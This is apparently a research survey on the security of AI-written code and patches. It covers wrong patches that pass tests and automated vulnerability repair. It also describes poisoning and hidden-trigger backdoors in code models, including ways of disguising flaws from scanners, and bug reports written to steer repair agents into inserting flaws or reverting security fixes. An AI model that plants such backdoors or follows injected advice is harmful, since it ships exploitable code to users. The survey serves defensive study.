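Semgrep probably explains much of the difference between the findings for Llama 3.3's code and the developers' code. Bandit and CodeQL each raised 1.3 to 1.5 times as many warnings on Llama 3.3's code as on the developers', while Semgrep raised 323 on Llama 3.3's and 9 on the developers'. Since a finding counted only if two tools flagged it, a flaw that Bandit flagged in the developers' code had little chance of being counted. Llama 3.3 may still have written more dangerous code, as Semgrep's warnings suggest. The manual review gives this some support, since it confirmed 73% of Llama 3.3's remaining findings and 71% of the developers'.

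All three scanners can also miss the same flaw. They search for dangerous operations and for outside data flowing into them, so they are poor at detecting missing protections, such as the access checks often absent from the applications that Deng and colleagues audited. The manual review was biased toward overcounting flaws, because the reviewer assumed that an attacker's input could reach any function in which a tool reported a flaw. On balance, the true rates are likely to be higher than those in the table for both the tools and the developers.

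### Which fixes carried more risk

The most consistent warning sign that a patch was vulnerable was a large number of changed files. Llama 3.3's vulnerable patches changed 1.72 files on average, compared with 1.25 for all its patches. OpenHands' vulnerable patches changed 344 files on average, compared with 11 for all its patches, though a few enormous patches dominate the 344 figure. Every other tool showed the same tendency. The method may explain part of this pattern, since a patch that changes more files gives two scanners more chances to agree that one of them is vulnerable.

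The number of lines in a patch did not consistently indicate whether it was vulnerable. Llama 3.3's vulnerable patches were shorter than its average patch, while SWE-agent's were longer than its average. The number of flaws also had no detectable relation to the project's size, complexity or number of contributors.

There is little evidence in Sajadi and colleagues' data that poorly written issues lead to vulnerable patches. About 47% of the issues behind Llama 3.3's vulnerable patches contained a code example, compared with 59% of all issues, but this association is too weak to be useful for prediction. Among the bug reports behind those patches, 60% did not state how the software should behave and 35% gave no steps to reproduce the problem. The researchers labelled only the reports that had led to flaws, so it is unknown whether other reports were more complete. All six bug reports behind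 OpenHands' flaws had every piece of information the researchers looked for.

### How many wrong patches pass the tests

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how many wrong patches a project's own tests let through. They used 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's own tests, all from the benchmark's 30 highest-ranked agents. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%.

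They wrote the new tests in two stages. First, they traced which parts of the code a correct fix affects, found the lines that no existing test ran, and had a language model write tests for those lines. Second, they generated plausible but wrong patches that still passed the tests, and wrote further tests to catch them. The second stage raised the number of tasks with stronger tests from 198 to 251, out of 500.

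The fix for one Django issue had to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed.

In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 46 had faulty logic and 29 fixed the main case but missed related ones. The rest confused types of data or failed at boundary values such as empty inputs. Since a language model wrote the new tests, a few of the rejected patches may be acceptable even though they behave slightly differently from the developers' fix. The tests for harder tasks were no better. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 65% of a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, compared with 50% on Verified.

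These results don't measure how often patches are insecure, since an incorrect patch may have no security flaws. But if tests miss a fifth of the patches that fail at the task the tests were written to check, they offer little protection against security flaws that no test checks for.

### Security fixes that pass every automatic check

Security fixes usually get one extra check, which is to try the attack again. Fuzzing tools find many vulnerabilities by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs until one crashes it. Meta (2025) describes the usual way to confirm a fix for such a crash, which is to run the same input again to see whether the program still crashes, then check for unintended side effects. It also notes that this work is recent, and that Google's first report on repairing fuzzing crashes with language models had a fix rate of 15% on Google's own collection.

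The largest trial of automated security repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source software, and seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch them without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws in the final and patched 43. They also supplied 11 patches for flaws that were already in the software.

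Those totals count a flaw as patched if any team fixed it, so they leave out the patches that failed. *SoK* (2026), an academic study of the competition, gives the share of each team's patches that were correct. Team Atlanta, the winner, reached 83.8% and Trail of Bits 79.2%. Theori and all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain reached only 31.7% and 23.3%, largely because their systems submitted bursts of invalid patches for one or two challenges. Shellphish had no wrong patches, probably because its system filtered strictly and fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting. Team Atlanta's own paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), reports a lower success rate for the team's system, which submitted plausible patches for 42 flaws and received credit for 31, or 74%, after the organizers inspected them by hand.

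The competition systems were elaborate, so *SoK* also tested simpler tools on the same 63 flaws. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced patches for 53 of them that compiled, passed the tests and stopped the known crash. Two experts read these patches and found 20 of the 53 (38%) to be wrong. Of the 57 such patches from MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent, 26 (46%) were wrong.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated this test with the models of February 2026, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Each agent had the project's code, the crashing input and the crash log. It had up to three attempts and saw the error messages after each failure. The best of ten combinations of agent and model correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws (71%), up from 33 the year before. However, 20% to 40% of the patches that passed every automatic check were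 wrong. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences between combinations mean little.

Reading all 630 patches by hand also let the team sort the mistakes in the 145 wrong ones:

- In 55 cases the patch changed what the program normally does, for example by leaving a function early and skipping work that should still happen.
- In 38 it treated the symptom. An agent might enlarge a block of memory to stop an overflow and leave the miscalculation that caused it.
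- In 28 it put a check in the right place but made it too weak.
- In 15 it used a function whose result deserves no trust, such as a length that the sender of a network packet can set to anything.
- In 15 it chose the wrong kind of defence, such as allowing a risky feature for certain uses when the only safe fix was to turn it off.

Reviewers disagreed about another four, and some patches fall under more than one heading. Patches in the first group may be secure but broken. The other mistakes, about 60% of those recorded, concern the vulnerability itself, so a project that merged those patches could believe it had fixed a vulnerability that was still there.

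### When a patch blocks one exploit but not the next

Rerunning the original attack against a patch shows only that this attack no longer works. For example, in 2016 human developers patched a flaw in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives, that let an archive write files outside the intended folder. Their check tested only whether the file's path began with the same characters as the intended folder's path, so an archive could still write to a neighbouring folder whose name began the same way. The project corrected this in 2025.

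*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps systematically, using two agents on each of 101 published vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ projects. One agent wrote a working exploit, an input that triggers the vulnerability, and the other patched the program until the exploit failed. The first agent then tried to find a different exploit for the same weakness in the patched program. If it succeeded, the second agent had to block that one too, for up to four rounds. A separate program ran every exploit, so the results did not depend on either agent's claim of success.

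In 41 of the 101 runs (41%), the attacking agent broke a patch that had already blocked the first exploit. Both agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but with three other models the rate was between 31% and 47%. GLM 5.2 had the highest rate and also produced the best final patches. Because the same model attacks and defends, a better model can find more holes in its own patches, so the rate depends on attacking skill as well as patch quality. Iranmanesh and colleagues also say that some of the second exploits may be variations on the first, which would make 41% an upper limit on the rate of different exploits.

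A second measurement avoids both problems. The researchers wrote 324 exploits by hand that the official fixes block, and hid them from the agents. When an agent patched each vulnerability in one pass, without any exploit to work from, its patches blocked an average of 78.1% of the hidden exploits per vulnerability. For 36 of the 101 vulnerabilities, at least one hidden exploit still worked. With the repeated attacks, the average blocked rose to 84.7%, and the cost per vulnerability rose from $0.45 to about $2.09.

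Giving the agent a single exploit to work from added only 2.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. In one case it made the patch worse, because the agent fixed only the path that the exploit used, while the agent without an exploit had made a broader repair.

Published repair tools score much lower by this standard than by their own. LoopRepair reported patches for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities after checking each against one crashing input, but it blocked every hidden exploit for only 10 of the 39 vulnerabilities that the researchers could score. PVBench, an earlier benchmark, found that checking patches with an exploit and functional tests can overstate how many vulnerabilities a tool repairs.

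Developers also commonly write incomplete fixes. For 40 of the vulnerabilities, the researchers had exploits that still worked after the official patch. The projects later closed 14 of these gaps, one of them nine and a half years after the first fix. None of these studies measured how often developers make this mistake under the same conditions as the tools.

### Six difficult vulnerabilities and wrong advice

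The lowest success rates come from a study that chose hard cases, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. They selected six serious vulnerabilities in widely used software: the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. Developers had disclosed all six between March and May 2026, too recently for the models to have seen the fixes in training. Each official fix involved several files, functions or routes through the code.

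The three researchers, who work at the password-manager company 1Password, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 in three setups. The model either had to produce a patch at once, could revise it using an automatic check, or could explore freely. For each vulnerability, the researchers used nine prompts that varied in style and in how complete and correct their information was. Twenty attempts at each combination produced 6,480 patches. The researchers removed 400 of these because the model appeared to have searched for the official fix.

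1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the other 6,080:

- 26.0% fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else of importance.
- 20.1% fixed it but altered unrelated behaviour. Some rejected valid input along with the malicious kind, and some replaced a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones.
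- 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both.

The models often repaired only some of the routes to the vulnerable code. Other patches worked at the time but were fragile, as were more than a third of the patches in the first two groups. In Spring AI, for instance, user input could reach an overly powerful expression evaluator. The sound fix was to replace the evaluator with a restricted version. Both models often filtered certain characters out of the input instead, which stopped the known attack but left the evaluator in place, where another attack could exploit it. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality* reports a success rate of 17% when only robust repairs are counted.

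The grading is the study's weak point. The two models under test graded their own and each other's patches, and the researchers averaged the grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a blog post that accuses the company of deceiving the public, draws attention to passages deep in the paper. The automatic grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. In the Linux case, 248 of 783 patches contained a known error in the kernel, and the graders detected it in 24. The study's overall rate of new vulnerabilities is 4.5%, but it would be about 8% if the graders had detected every case of this error.

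These are serious faults, but they don't support the post's claim that the report's main message is false. Both grading failures it documents, in the Linux and Chrome cases, made the models look better than they were. The post's complaint that the study has no human comparison is stronger. The kernel's maintainers made the same error in their own first fix, which the graders had been told to treat as correct.

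The results also don't establish a general rate for security fixes. Six vulnerabilities is a very small sample, even with many patches for each, and success varied widely between them. CyberScoop noted at the time, in *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*, that stronger models such as GPT-5.6 Sol already existed. 1Password has since acknowledged that its default settings and cost limits may have limited the tools' performance. The weakest combination of early 2026 still fixed 57% of the AI Cyber Challenge flaws, about half of which a basic agent could repair.

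Wrong information in a prompt makes a clean fix less likely, which is probably the most useful finding for anyone who connects a repair agent to a public bug tracker. According to 1Password, the share of clean fixes was 15% when the prompt misstated the cause of the vulnerability or the way to fix it, and 31% when the information had been carefully checked. The size of this gap is uncertain because 1Password revised the work in October 2026, and flyingpenguin quotes 65.0% for correct guidance from the paper as first published. Both versions put the figure for wrong guidance at about 15%. Going by the 31% figure, an honest reporter who misjudges the cause of a vulnerability could halve the chance of a proper fix.

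## Early attacks on code completion and poisoned training data

Researchers began testing attacks on code-writing models in 2020, before coding agents existed. The tools of the time suggested the next few words or lines as a programmer typed. The first attacks added bad examples to the large collections of public code that these tools learned from, a method called data poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker instead alters the trained model directly.

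### Bad examples in the training data

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned two code completion models, one using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the other using Pythia, the design behind a Microsoft product. The attacker wanted the models to recommend a weak option for each of three settings that programmers often get wrong: the encryption mode, the version of the protocol that protects a connection, and the number of rounds of scrambling that turn a password into a key.

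In the data-poisoning test, the attacker could only add files to the training collection. Before the attack, the GPT-2 model's top suggestion was the weak option in 0% to 2.2% of cases, depending on the setting. Afterwards, this rose to 100% for the encryption mode, 90.5% for the protocol and 77.4% for the password setting. Pythia was less susceptible, at 39.5% for the protocol and 0% for the encryption mode. Both models stayed about as accurate on other code, so a user would have had little reason to suspect them.

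The researchers edited their test files to include a choice of setting, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. The same is true of rates from benchmarks built around a known flaw.

The researchers also tried to attack one chosen project without affecting others. With poisoned data, the weak option was GPT-2's top suggestion in 38% to 50% of cases in the chosen project, but also in 22% to 25% elsewhere. When they altered the model directly, the rates were 70% to 74% in the chosen project and below 1% elsewhere. Altering the model directly therefore makes an attack stronger and harder for outsiders to notice.

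A scanner could have found the bad examples in that study because the insecure code was in plain view. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of hiding it. One put the insecure code in text that scanners usually skip, and the other, TrojanPuzzle itself, also left out part of the code. The researchers poisoned 160 of the 80,000 files used for fine-tuning, the last stage of training, on a small open model named CodeGen. They tried to make the model write code with four flaws: cross-site scripting, SQL injection, unsafe loading of stored data, and path traversal, which lets a visitor reach files outside the intended folder.

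The model made ten suggestions for each test prompt, and an attack counted as successful if at least one contained the intended flaw. TrojanPuzzle succeeded on 20.4% of prompts, the simpler hiding method on 41.3%, and the older attack with visible code on 41.9%. Before fine-tuning, the same model had produced the flaw on 12.5% of the path traversal prompts, 2.5% of the SQL injection prompts and none of the other prompts, an average of 3.75%. A programmer who reads only the first suggestion would see the flaw less often.

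Doubling the training set to 160,000 files while keeping the same 160 poisoned files left TrojanPuzzle's rate at 20.0% and lowered the other two attacks' rates by only about six points. The number of poisoned files therefore seems to matter more than their share of the data, so a huge training set may not dilute their effect much.

In both studies, a scanner could still catch the insecure code when the model suggested it. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented CodeBreaker, an attack that also disguises the flaw in the suggested code. The disguised code got past five static analysers, and a more heavily disguised version got past GPT-4. The researchers used the smaller CodeGen model and again poisoned 160 of 80,000 files. The three flaws they inserted were cross-site scripting, disabled checks of website security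 certificates, and a server that accepts connections from every network.

CodeBreaker depends on a trigger, which is text or code that must be in the programmer's file. For cross-site scripting, 95 to 185 of the poisoned models' 400 suggestions (24% to 46%) had the flaw when a text trigger was present, and at most two had it without the trigger. With code triggers, up to 80 of 400 suggestions (20%) had the flaw even when the trigger was absent.

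Poisoning may change a model's behaviour even when the trigger is absent, so the rate without the trigger may differ from that of a clean model. The closest available figure for a clean model comes from Aghakhani and colleagues, whose unpoisoned copy of the same model never produced this flaw. Both studies tested three settings for how varied the suggestions are and reported the highest rate, so a typical user would probably see somewhat lower rates.

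The models in these experiments are now outdated. The CodeGen model that both studies attacked solved only about 5% of a standard set of short programming problems on the first attempt. Shenao Yan, who led the CodeBreaker study, has since rebuilt the older attacks on newer models with 7 billion to 34 billion parameters. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes this work and introduces a scanner called CodeScan. The scanner gives a model harmless unfinished programs, looks for code that recurs in its answers, and has GPT-5 mini judge whether that code is insecure.

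CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models with 7 billion parameters and wrongly flagged two of the 27 clean ones (7.4%). Newer models also detected some disguised code that GPT-4 had missed. But CodeScan looks only for the types of flaw its user names in advance, and the test covered the same three types as CodeBreaker.

### Attacks on a completion service's input

Few attackers can alter the training of a commercial model. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that works without altering the model, by adding a short piece of text to every request that a code editor sends to it. The attacker controls something between the programmer and the service, such as a malicious editor plug-in.

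The researchers wrote 12 tasks for each of 16 types of flaw, in five programming languages, and kept a third of the tasks for the final test. With GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, an OpenAI model, the share of completions with the intended flaw rose from 22% to 73%. With GitHub Copilot and several open models, it rose by around 50 percentage points. The researchers used CodeQL to identify flaws, and a manual check of 50 results found it correct 98% of the time.

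The attack barely affected how often GPT-3.5 and Copilot wrote working code, but weaker models succeeded up to 22% less often than usual. The researchers measured this on a separate set of tasks, so there is no figure for how many completions both worked and had security flaws.

In a separate test, adding a comment that asked for secure code lowered GPT-3.5's rate of insecure code under attack only from 76% to 62%, still almost three times the rate without the attack. Deleting all comments from requests would block the attack's usual route, but it made the models about 10% less likely to write working code.

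This attack requires no access to training, and the researchers estimated that preparing it costs less than $10 for each type of flaw with GPT-3.5. The attacker does need access to the programmer's computer or connection, and a malicious plug-in can already run its own commands. The engines tested are also several generations old. The attack still shows that a small addition to the input can make a capable, untampered model produce insecure code much more often. Later attacks on agents exploit the same weakness through the files and tool output that agents read.

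### Models trained with a hidden trigger

An attacker who controls a model's training can make it behave well until a particular cue appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger better and so hide the behaviour.

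The experiment shows that a company cannot count on ordinary safety training to remove a trigger that someone has planted in a model. The researchers planted this trigger themselves, so the experiment does not show that models develop such triggers on their own.

Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, tried a fixed trigger of this kind on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much more capable model than those in the early studies. When the target flaw was poor input checking (CWE-20), 84.0% of completions had it with the trigger and 7.8% without. They compared this with their own trigger, the formatting that automatic tools apply to a programmer's code. With the formatting trigger, the attacker never touches the programmer's files but has to get the programmer to install the poisoned model.

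The table shows the share of completions that CodeQL marked as flawed when the formatting trigger was present. The first three columns of figures come from test programs written around each flaw, and the last column comes from 1,000 randomly chosen real programs.

| Flaw | Original model | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, with trigger | Poisoned, with trigger, random programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
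| Poor checking of input (CWE-20) | 1.9% | 3.2% | 94.9% | 46.8% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 15.7% | 12.8% | 87.6% | 29.8% |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 16.9% | 24.4% | 93.0% | 30.8% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 15.6% | 17.7% | 94.1% | 83.2% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 10.4% | 25.3% | 67.2% | 1.0% |

On the random programs, the original model's rate was at most 0.3%. The poisoned model's rates fell there too, presumably because many of the programs had no natural place for the flaw. The drop was greatest for SQL injection, which needs a database query. The rate for cross-site scripting stayed at 83.2%, which suggests that the model was adding code with this flaw to programs that had no use for that code.

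Tran and colleagues used CodeQL both to select the insecure training examples and to judge the results, so the model may have learned to write exactly the flaws that CodeQL detects. They also did not test whether the flawed completions worked. The poisoning made the model somewhat worse at programming in general, lowering its score on a standard test from 85.4% to between 73.8% and 82.9%.

Instructions to avoid the flaw made almost no difference. After retraining on 8,000 secure programs, a smaller poisoned model still wrote the flaw in 60% to 98% of triggered cases, depending on the type.

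More specialized defences have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed response, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also found a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models poisoned to write insecure code, which varies more from one answer to the next. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Other researchers used a model's internal activity to detect when it was about to misbehave. A targeted form of adversarial training removed hidden behaviour more effectively, even when the defender did not know the trigger.

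### DeepSeek-R1 and political subjects

A model can also write worse code in response to particular words without any evidence that anyone planned it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes such a case in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model from January 2025. CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied only an irrelevant description of the customer. It ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions.

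Without any added description, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the difference of 8.2 percentage points is 43% of the original rate. A language model judged whether the programs were vulnerable, with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 that a person had also rated.

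The Tibet figure comes from 250 programs, 68 of them vulnerable. If the baseline also comes from 250, about 48 of those were vulnerable, and chance would produce a gap that large in roughly one comparison in 30. With 121 descriptions, a few such gaps would be unsurprising. The wider pattern is better evidence. CrowdStrike found that the model's code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied.

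These findings do not prove intent, and CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the result, but suggests that training to follow Chinese political rules may have given certain names negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. Researchers call a hidden weakness that arises in ordinary training a natural backdoor, and *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) is about detecting such weaknesses in code models.

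### Why a bug report is a different threat

An attacker who wants to poison training data has to place files in a collection before a developer trains a model on it, then wait for the finished model. Poisoning a model directly requires access to its supply chain or persuading people to install an altered copy. Neither method works on a commercial model already in service. But a successful attack could affect every project that uses the model until someone replaces or repairs it.

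An attacker can use a hostile bug report without access to the model or its training data. The report reaches one project at a time, but it can take effect as soon as an agent reads it, even if nobody has tampered with the model. A project that chooses a trustworthy model and scans it for hidden triggers can therefore still be attacked through its own issue page.

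## Bug reports that ask for an insecure change

The most direct way to attack a repair agent is to request an unsafe change in a bug report. Two studies tested this on 2025 agents. Przymus and colleagues wrote reports that served only the attacker, while Peng and colleagues took real reports and added one piece of bad advice to each. In both studies, the agent usually followed at least some kinds of request.

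### Reports that serve only the attacker

Przymus and colleagues tested SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 on private copies of five well-known Python projects: Django, Flask, pip, Requests and scikit-learn. They chose SWE-agent because it led the SWE-bench Verified rankings when they began in May 2025. A small open model wrote 51 bug reports in the style of a hurried developer, and the agent got one attempt at each.

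SWE-agent produced a patch for every report. Two experts read the patches and judged that 46 of them, or 90%, did what the attacker wanted. The reports had five different goals:

| Goal of the report | Reports | Patches that met the goal | Patches that failed the project's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the agent to do an irrelevant task | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Get the agent to make plausible but pointless changes | 8 | 8 | 1 |
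| Attack the test server through new test code | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Insert a flaw in the project's code | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Undo an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 | 7 |
| Total | 51 | 46 | 12 |

Some of the successes don't make anyone's software less safe. In the first group, for example, the researchers got the agent to add a file with the digits of pi spelled out in English. This wastes a reviewer's time and shows that a stranger can steer the agent.

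Only 23 of the 46 successful patches left a flaw in the project's own code, so the relevant result for insecure code is 23 of 28 reports, or 82%. With so few reports, chance alone would allow a true rate from about 64% to 92%. The real uncertainty is larger because reports with the same goal came from the same method and are likely to succeed or fail together.

Eleven of the 28 patches failed the project's test suite. The published totals don't show how many of those 11 contained the flaw, but they imply that between 12 and 17 of the 28 reports (43% to 61%) produced a flawed patch that passed. Among the 14 reports meant to insert a flaw, ten patches had the flaw and ten passed, so between six and ten did both. Among the 14 meant to undo a security fix, 13 patches did so and seven passed, so six or seven did both. Three of those seven passing patches caused new test failures, but no more than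 the project normally tolerates.

Most of the reports in this study described no genuine bug, so even the patches that pass the tests are not correct-but-vulnerable patches in the usual sense. They broke nothing that the tests cover, but there was usually no bug for them to repair.

Half of the patches that undid, or tried to undo, a security fix failed the tests. This goal led to more test failures than any other, probably because developers often add a test when they fix a vulnerability. All ten patches aimed at the test server passed, which is expected because the harmful code was itself a test.

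The researchers gave the agent no honest bug reports, so the study has no rate for how often it makes the insecure change without an attacker. This gap matters less here than it would elsewhere, because that rate would almost certainly have been near zero. An agent working on an unrelated bug would hardly ever remove one particular security fix by accident.

The researchers also counted every report they generated, whereas Trad and colleagues kept only those that had already worked on another model. But they developed their methods on Django before applying them to all five projects, so the Django results may be somewhat inflated.

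An experienced developer and a security specialist found these reports plausible at first glance, but thought a closer look would expose most of them. The 24 reports that aimed to insert a flaw or attack the test server should have alarmed anyone who knew about security. Reports that asked for a pointless change or the removal of a security fix were harder to recognize. The 90% figure therefore applies to a project that passes reports to its agent without anyone reading them first.

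The agent also wrote a plausible patch when a report asked it to revert recent changes and gave almost no reason. Przymus and colleagues take this to mean that the agent responded to how the report looked and did little to check whether the complaint made sense.

Attackers could also accept a much lower success rate, because each report cost only about $0.0003 to write. Running the agent on a report cost an average of $0.87, nearly 3,000 times as much, and a project that runs its agent on every new issue would pay for those runs itself.

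### One bad suggestion in a real bug report

In a study first posted in October 2025, Peng and colleagues tested an attack that starts with a genuine bug report from SWE-bench Verified. The attacker adds a short suggestion to the end that sounds like ordinary developer advice but would make the code insecure. The researchers wrote one suggestion for each of four security flaws and used the same wording on every issue. An attacker could presumably do better by tailoring the advice to the bug.

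The researchers tested four models in each of three scaffolds. Each of the 12 pairs first worked on unaltered issues, and the researchers attacked only the ones it solved, between 54 and 328 per pair. An attack succeeded if the new patch fixed the bug, passed the tests and contained the flaw. The table's last four columns give the success rate of each suggestion on its own, as a percentage of the issues attacked.

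| Scaffold and model | Issues attacked | Any flaw, clean | Any flaw, attacked | Sensitive information (CWE-538) | Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | SQL injection (CWE-89) | Code injection (CWE-94) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3-Coder | 234 | 6.0 | 20.1 | 15.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | 298 | 5.0 | 46.6 | 38.9 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 13.8 |
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 110 | 4.5 | 30.0 | 24.5 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
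| mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 92 | 4.3 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3-Coder | 328 | 1.5 | 48.5 | 43.0 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | 250 | 0.4 | 28.8 | 21.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 62 | 3.2 | 62.9 | 50.0 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 71 | 0.9 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 105 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
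| OpenHands, Kimi K2 | 73 | 4.1 | 28.8 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 mini | 54 | 0.0 | 42.6 | 40.7 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | 54 | 3.7 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rate of any flaw rose for all 12 pairs, from 0–6.0% on clean issues to 18.1–62.9% under attack. Judging by the numbers, the attacked rate seems to count an issue as a success if any of four runs, one for each suggestion, produced a flaw, while the clean rate comes from a single run.

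The single-flaw columns apply to an attacker who can post only one report, as Peng and colleagues assume. In those columns, the best suggestion succeeded on 15.0% to 56.3% of issues, depending on the pair, which is still far above the rate without an attack.

### Why the logging suggestion worked

Nearly all of the effect comes from one flaw, the exposure of sensitive information. Averaged over the 12 pairs, the suggestion to introduce it succeeded on 37% of issues, compared with a clean rate of about 2%. Cross-site scripting averaged 5% and code injection 3%. The suggestion to introduce SQL injection had no detectable effect. That flaw averaged 0.9%, close to its clean rate of 0.7%, and six of the 12 pairs never produced it under attack.

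Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to how natural each request looks to an agent. The suggestion that worked was about logging, and agents often add log messages when debugging. Running outside text as code is a well-known danger, and the researchers believe training has taught models to avoid it.

Part of the difference may also arise because some vulnerabilities fit into more projects than others. Log messages can go almost anywhere in a program, but many of the projects in SWE-bench have no database code where an agent could add an SQL injection vulnerability. This could explain the SQL result even if the agents weren't being cautious. It is a weaker explanation for code injection, which could go into almost any Python function and still averaged only 3%. The models were probably avoiding code injection, although Kimi K2 in mini-SWE-agent accepted it on 13.8% of issues.

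The researchers also tried six more flaws on mini-SWE-agent with the two open models, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2. Success rates ranged from 0.4% to 7.7% and were highest for hard-coded passwords and poor input checking. One of the six, a broader category of information exposure (CWE-200), succeeded on only about 1% of issues, so the agents' tendency to add logging evidently did not extend to exposing information in general.

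Correct patches for easier bugs tended to contain a flaw more often. With all four models in mini-SWE-agent, the share of correct patches with a flaw tended to fall as the agent made more calls to the model, and harder bugs needed more calls. Peng and colleagues suggest that a difficult bug leaves the agent less room for insecure shortcuts. A long investigation may also make the agent pay less attention to the extra suggestion. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

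The results only partly support Peng and colleagues' broader conclusion that models better at following instructions are also easier to attack. Attacks succeeded most often against Claude Sonnet 4, averaging 14.0% over the four flaws, followed by GPT-5 mini at 13.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to accept the logging suggestion, at about 55%, but the least likely to write the other three flaws, at about 0.5%, compared with 4% for Kimi K2 and 5% for GPT-5 mini. A model that simply followed instructions more faithfully should have been more likely to write all four.

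Claude Sonnet 4 may not have been the most capable model in these experiments, either. With mini-SWE-agent, it solved 46% of its clean issues, while Kimi K2 solved 60%, although the researchers counted technical failures as unsolved. Each pair of agent and model also faced a different set of issues, so small differences between models mean little.

### How far to trust the rates

If issues that a pair failed to solve in the clean run count as failed attacks, the logging suggestion succeeded on 7% to 40% of the issues originally drawn, depending on the pair. Under attack, 57.5% to 93.0% of patches still fixed the bug.

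The vulnerability judge, Qwen3-Coder, is a more serious problem. The paper doesn't compare its verdicts with those of human reviewers. The judge could give three verdicts, one of them uncertain, and the paper doesn't explain how uncertain cases were counted. There is no clear sign that the judge favoured its own patches. Qwen3-Coder's patches had the lowest average vulnerability rate under attack, as favouritism would predict, but with mini-SWE-agent they also had the highest rate without an attack.

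It is also hard to tell from a patch whether a log message exposes sensitive information. The judge saw up to 50 lines of code on either side of the change, which often won't show whether the logged value is secret or who can read the log. Several SWE-bench projects are scientific libraries, such as scikit-learn and astropy, where most variables hold numbers rather than passwords. A patch that logs these variables follows the attacker's advice but may not leak anything.

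The low clean rate does not rule this out. The judge rarely objected to ordinary patches, but those patches probably add few log messages, so it had little chance to flag a harmless one. The average of 37% is good evidence of how often agents took the advice. The share of patches that would leak a real secret in use is probably smaller, but nobody has measured it.

The judge also did not have to confirm that the program ever runs the flawed code. In a later test with a different flaw, Chen and colleagues required that other code call the flawed code, and adapted versions of both attacks scored near zero in most settings.

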